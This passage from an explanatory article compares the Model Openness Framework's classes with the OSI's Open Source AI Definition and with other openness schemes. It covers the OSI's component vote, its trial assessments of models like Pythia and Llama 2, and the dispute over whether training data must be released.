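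The MOF class is a better guide than the European index to what users are permitted to do with a model. Licensing is only one of the index's 14 features, so a model with a restrictive licence can still do well on the other 13.

### What a class does not measure

White and colleagues exclude several things from the framework's scope: AI safety (including bias, fairness and trustworthiness), security and privacy, performance testing, red-teaming (in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave), and the components needed to run a model as a service. They acknowledge that the MOF does not measure how well a model works and that bias and other harms remain a concern.

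The framework requires evaluation results, but the developer chooses what to test, and the results have no effect on the class. BAAI reports that Aquila-VL-2B averaged 64.1 across 24 benchmarks, ahead of the four similar models in its comparison, but it would still be in Class I if it had come last. A developer can also satisfy the requirement without testing for bias, or by publishing results that show that the model is badly biased.

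White and colleagues argue that openness helps indirectly, because outsiders can audit published models and data for such problems. This is a good reason to value Class I, which lets auditors examine the training data as well as the finished model. But a Class I rating means only that the materials for an audit are available, not that anyone has done one. The Generative AI Commons addresses these matters in its separate Responsible Generative AI Framework. Le Hors lists the framework's nine principles, which include safety, privacy and fairness. A model's MOF class does not depend on any of them.

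## How the framework compares with the Open Source AI Definition

The OSI's Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) is a single test that an AI system either passes or fails, whereas the MOF sorts models into classes. The OSI worked from the MOF's list of components but selected different items from it, so a model can meet either standard and fail the other.

### What the definition requires

Under version 1.0, the Open Source Initiative requires an AI system to grant the same four freedoms as open source software. To exercise them, people need the "preferred form to make modifications", which for ordinary software is the source code. For machine learning, the developer must supply:

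- *Parameters*: the weights and similar settings, under terms that the OSI has approved.
- *Code*: all the source code that trains and runs the system, including the code that processes and filters the data, under OSI-approved licences.
- *Data information*: enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent system". The developer must describe all the data, including any that nobody may share, and explain where it came from and how they selected, labelled and filtered it. They must also list the data that is public or available from third parties, even for a fee, and say where to get it.

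These requirements are the same whether the developer releases a complete system, a model or only a set of weights.

It is less clear whether developers must publish data that they are free to share, because the definition's text and the Open Source Initiative's guidance differ. The text of version 1.0 requires only the description and the lists. But the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* says that developers must share open data, meaning data that anyone may copy, modify and pass on. The initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* likewise calls for the complete training data unless distribution is impossible.

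### How the OSI used the framework

In early 2024 the OSI asked four working groups, each studying one system, to vote on a pre-release version of the MOF's component list. *Report on working group recommendations*, a thread on the OSI's forum, explains the choice of systems. Pythia, a language model from EleutherAI, was an open science project with a permissive licence. BLOOM was also an open science project but had a restrictive licence. Llama 2 was a commercial product with a restrictive licence and limited scientific detail. OpenCV, a software library for computer vision, represented machine learning outside generative AI.

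Members voted on whether people need each component to use, study, modify or share the system. The Open Source Initiative then compared each component's total votes with the mean total, μ. It classed a component as required if it had more than 2μ votes, likely required between 1.5μ and 2μ, maybe required between μ and 1.5μ, likely not required between 0.5μ and μ, and not required below 0.5μ.

This rule ranks the components against one another, so it does not measure whether most members thought a component was necessary. If every member had voted for every component, each total would have equalled μ and none would have counted as required.

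The architecture, the weights, the supporting libraries, and the training and inference code were all rated as required. Preprocessing code was rated as likely required, and training datasets as maybe required. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) drew its line between these last two categories, so the definition included preprocessing code and left out training data. On the forum, the organisers justified this by pointing to a large drop in votes between the two. In its later account, the OSI says it drew the line "arbitrarily", to test whether a definition without training data would let in models that were clearly not open.

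Forum participants objected that two of the four systems had restrictive licences and could never have qualified. The organisers answered that licences were irrelevant at this stage and that the four groups had voted similarly. Two of the eight members of the Llama 2 group were Meta employees, and only that group could cast negative votes. The OSI removed the negative votes after a complaint and got the same result. The vote is reasonable evidence of which parts practitioners consider most useful for modifying a model, but weak support for the exact position of the line.

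### The two standards side by side

The table's MOF column gives the lowest class that requires each component. The OSAID column follows the definition and a checklist that volunteers developed from the MOF paper.

| Component | MOF | OSAID |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Class III | Required |
| Final weights | Class III | Required |
| Technical report | Class III | Can supply data information |
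| Evaluation results | Class III | Optional |
| Model card | Class III | Optional |
| Data card | Class III | Can supply data information |
| Sample outputs | Optional | Optional |
| Training, validation and testing code | Class II | Required |
| Inference code | Class II | Required |
| Evaluation code | Class II | Optional |
| Evaluation data | Class II | Optional |
| Supporting libraries and tools | Optional in Class II, but the detailed rules require the developer's own | Required |
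| Research paper | Class I; an alternative to the technical report in Class III | Can supply data information |
| Training datasets | Class I, under any licence or none | Data information required; OSI guidance also expects shareable data |
| Data preprocessing code | Class I | Required |
| Intermediate weights | Class I | An example in the text, not clearly required |
| Model metadata | Optional | Optional |

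In the checklist, the Open Source Initiative suggests thinking of its requirements as "a bar overlayed on the MOF range of classes", but no single class separates the releases that pass the OSAID from those that fail. As the table shows, the OSAID requires preprocessing code, which the MOF requires only in Class I, but does not require a model card, which the MOF requires even in Class III.

Heron, the invented university model, would stay in Class II if the laboratory wrote a full account of the training data but withheld the preprocessing code that removed duplicate and offensive pages. It would fail the OSAID, because the definition requires code that fully specifies how the developer processed and filtered the data.

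Suppose a company releases another language model, Curlew. The company publishes the architecture, the weights and all the training, inference and preprocessing code under Apache 2.0, together with complete data information under terms the OSI accepts. It does not write a model card or report any test results. Curlew meets the OSAID but qualifies for no MOF class, because even the lowest, Class III, requires both.

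Curlew's gap is easier to close than Heron's. The company could write a model card and run a public benchmark, whereas Heron's laboratory would have to release something it has chosen to withhold. The OSI set out to identify what people need to modify a system, which doesn't include test scores. The MOF also covers what a user needs to judge a model before adopting it.

Class I includes all the main code and weights that the OSAID requires, but a Class I model does not automatically meet the definition. The MOF only recommends what a data card should cover, so a developer could publish a huge archive of text with a few lines of description. According to the checklist, releasing the datasets should satisfy the data requirement, but the definition still requires a complete description of their origin, selection and labelling. The definition is the better authority, because the OSI warns that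 the checklist is "not an operating manual".

Licences can also cause a mismatch. White and colleagues note that the OSI had not approved the kind of data licence they recommend for weights. A developer who follows their advice may therefore lack the OSI-approved terms that the OSAID requires, even if the licence grants every freedom. Derived models pose a more serious problem. Aquila-VL-2B is in Class I but would seem to fail the OSAID because the data behind its two base models is undisclosed.

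### The OSI's trial assessments

Volunteers tested drafts of the definition on 13 systems, mostly in May 2024. Pythia passed, as did OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI, Amber and CrystalCoder from the LLM360 project, and Google's T5. The OSI judged that BLOOM, the coding model StarCoder2 and Falcon would probably pass if their developers changed the licences. Llama 2, xAI's Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed. Mixtral failed despite its Apache 2.0 licence, which shows that an open-source licence alone is not enough to pass. The two standards agree about BLOOM, whose licence also keeps it out of every MOF class.

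These results are better evidence about the definition than about the models. Most volunteers could not find enough documentation to finish their reviews, and LLM360 assessed its own models. The OSI's board had also insisted on a definition that some existing systems could meet. The reviewers were testing whether a definition that did not require the training data would admit Pythia, whose dataset faced a legal challenge, but exclude Grok, Phi and Llama. The trial suggested that it would, but did not independently show that this was the right place to draw the line between open and closed systems.

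The OSI says the results are not certifications and that it will review only legal documents, not individual systems. *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness*, by the European think tank Open Future, argues that a compliance process must eventually cover the systems themselves. The MOT does part of this by recording each component and its licence. A participant in the forum discussion *Why and how to certify Open Source AI* suggested that the tool could display OSAID compliance alongside the MOF class.

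### The dispute over training data

Critics of the OSAID mainly object that it does not require developers to release the training data itself. *The Case Against OSI's Open Source AI Definition* (Cassel, 2024) collects several of their views. Bruce Perens, who created the original Open Source Definition, considers training data to be the source code of an AI system. The Free Software Foundation holds that users need all four freedoms for the data as well as the software. It accepts that a developer may have good moral reasons to withhold medical records, but concludes that such a system would still be non-free, though using it might be excusable. Sam Johnston, a Debian developer, argues that outsiders need the data to check a model for bias and proprietary material.

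In its FAQ, the Open Source Initiative (OSI) argues that training data is not equivalent to source code, because people who modify a trained model do not necessarily start from its data. It adds that the law often lets a developer train on material but not redistribute it. For example, privacy rules protect health records, and a work may be in the public domain in one country but not another. The OSI argues that if the definition required all the data, open source AI would be limited to a tiny niche. With good data information, it says, a hospital could build a dataset with the same structure from its own patients' records, and other users could retrain the model on only the public portion of the data.

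This reply is convincing for medical records but less so for web pages that anyone can download. A contributor to the forum discussion *Squaring the Circle of Open Source AI without Data* points out that Amazon already hosts Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, for free. The niche may also be growing. Cassel cites a dataset of more than two trillion tokens (short units of text) that the French company Pleias released under permissive terms, as well as models with open data from AMD and the Allen Institute. The OSI's argument about modification also does not answer Johnston's point. Although an engineer can fine-tune a model without its original data, an auditor who has only the developer's description of that data must trust that it is accurate.

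People debating OpenMDW also disagree about training data. In TechTarget's *A legal minefield* (2026), Dolan, speaking for the Linux Foundation, says a strict data rule would effectively prevent open distribution, because developers often cannot share their training data. Fontana sees a consensus that the weights must have a genuine open source licence, but thinks there are still strong arguments for treating training data as the equivalent of source code.

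Class I of the MOF requires the datasets, as the critics demand. This does not exclude medical AI from the whole scheme, since a hospital that withholds patient records can still reach Class II, whereas a yes-or-no definition has no middle position. However, Class I does not fully meet the Free Software Foundation's demands, because the data may have a restrictive licence or none.

In its slides for the OSPO Alliance (2025), a group that promotes open source offices within organisations, the OSI described version 1.0 as a "conversation starter" and proposed fixing its major issues by the end of 2026. Perens and Amanda Brock, the head of OpenUK, were still unpersuaded a year after publication, according to FOSS Force (2025).

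### The Linux Foundation's own definitions

While the OSI was still drafting its definition, LF AI & Data published two definitions, which it described as extensions of the MOF. An "open source AI model" consists of the architecture, the weights and information about the training data, under licences that let anyone use, study, modify, share and sell them without restriction. An "open science AI model" must also include all the source code, training data, configuration files, research and documentation needed to reproduce a similar model.

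LF AI & Data's definition of an open source AI model does not require training code. Heron as first released, with its architecture, weights and documentation, would therefore meet that definition but not the OSI's. LF AI & Data says its scope is narrower because it defines models rather than whole systems, but the two definitions still conflict because the OSI applies its requirements to models and weights too. A developer can therefore withhold its training code and still call its model "open source" with LF AI & Data's support, although the OSI would object.

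The second definition is close to Class I but stricter about data, since it calls for licences that allow reproduction without restriction.

### One threshold or several grades

One contributor to the OSI forum discussion *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable* wrote that the definition "must be binary", like the one for software. Laws and purchasing contracts need a clear cutoff, and a single cutoff also makes false claims easier to identify. The Open Source Initiative lists combating openwashing among its reasons for writing the OSAID. Wolters Kluwer's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0*, a legal commentary, says this "take it or leave it" approach should help stop companies from capturing the term. But it suggests that tiers like the MOF's may be preferable, because only some projects will meet the OSI's requirements.

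The leading models may all fall short of the Open Source AI Definition. Stephen O'Grady of the analyst firm RedMonk surveyed 68 models in May 2026 and found that 28 were closed. Of the other 40, half had an OSI-approved licence, but none qualified as open source AI. He asks whether a definition matters if no major competitive model can satisfy it. The definition is still useful for exposing false claims to be open source. But it cannot distinguish weights under Apache 2.0 from weights with Llama-style restrictions, a difference that is crucial to a company choosing a model.

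Grades make that kind of distinction and give developers an accurate way to describe a partial release. They also make openwashing possible, because a company can advertise a low grade as if it were a high one. The MOF's lowest class is called "Open Model", and a reader may not realise that it requires neither training code nor data. The MOF's strict licence rule limits this risk. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) goes further than the MOF by proposing to replace "open source AI" with "open spectrum AI", a term for systems that are free and publicly available to some degree.

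Governments have also moved towards grades. The digital ministers of the G7, a group of large industrial democracies, approved a non-binding framework in Paris on 29 May 2026, and it appeared in early June. The G7 text states that openness "is not binary" and proposes four labels:

- *Weights Available AI* comes with weights and the code to run it, under a licence that restricts use.
- *Open Weights AI* includes the same parts under an open source licence.
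- *Open Source AI* adds the training code and the full training data, but allows data information in place of data that is legally or technically impossible to share.
- *Open Source AI with Open Data* allows no exception for data.

A model like Llama 2, which earns no class under the MOF, would be Weights Available AI. Heron, a Class II model, would be Open Weights AI, because the G7 counts preprocessing as part of the training code. The ministers ask anyone who describes a model as open to state at least which components are available. This would make openwashing harder if companies complied, and the lowest label sensibly avoids the word "open". The Open Source Initiative helped draft the G7 framework and says the framework's criteria for open source AI broadly follow the OSAID, but with a narrower exception for data. This implies that the OSAID's exception is broader than the OSI's guidance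 suggests.

The framework that Mozilla promoted in August 2026 has no tiers. It came out of a 2024 meeting of more than 40 researchers and policy specialists that Mozilla held with Columbia University, and was published in *Communications of the ACM*. Columbia IGP's *Openness as Antidote* lists the OSI among the institutions whose staff co-wrote the article. According to Mozilla's *A New Framework for Open Source AI*, the framework describes openness separately for data, code, weights, documentation and other parts, and deliberately does not prescribe a correct level. It also treats safety as a property of the whole system, including safeguards and moderation. The framework helps an honest developer describe a mixed release precisely, but it is less useful against misleading claims because it sets no minimum that a model must meet before its developer can call it open.

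The two approaches can also work together. In *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026), Mozilla co-founder Mitchell Baker proposes that the EU require publicly funded AI projects to meet the OSAID, then offer more money and computing time to those in higher MOF classes. She argues that this would let the EU act before the definition is settled. However, meeting one standard does not guarantee meeting the other. A project like Curlew would qualify for funding but have no MOF class, while one like Heron would have a class but not qualify. Funders would have to check each standard separately, and someone would have to read the data information, because the MOT does not assess whether a description is detailed enough.
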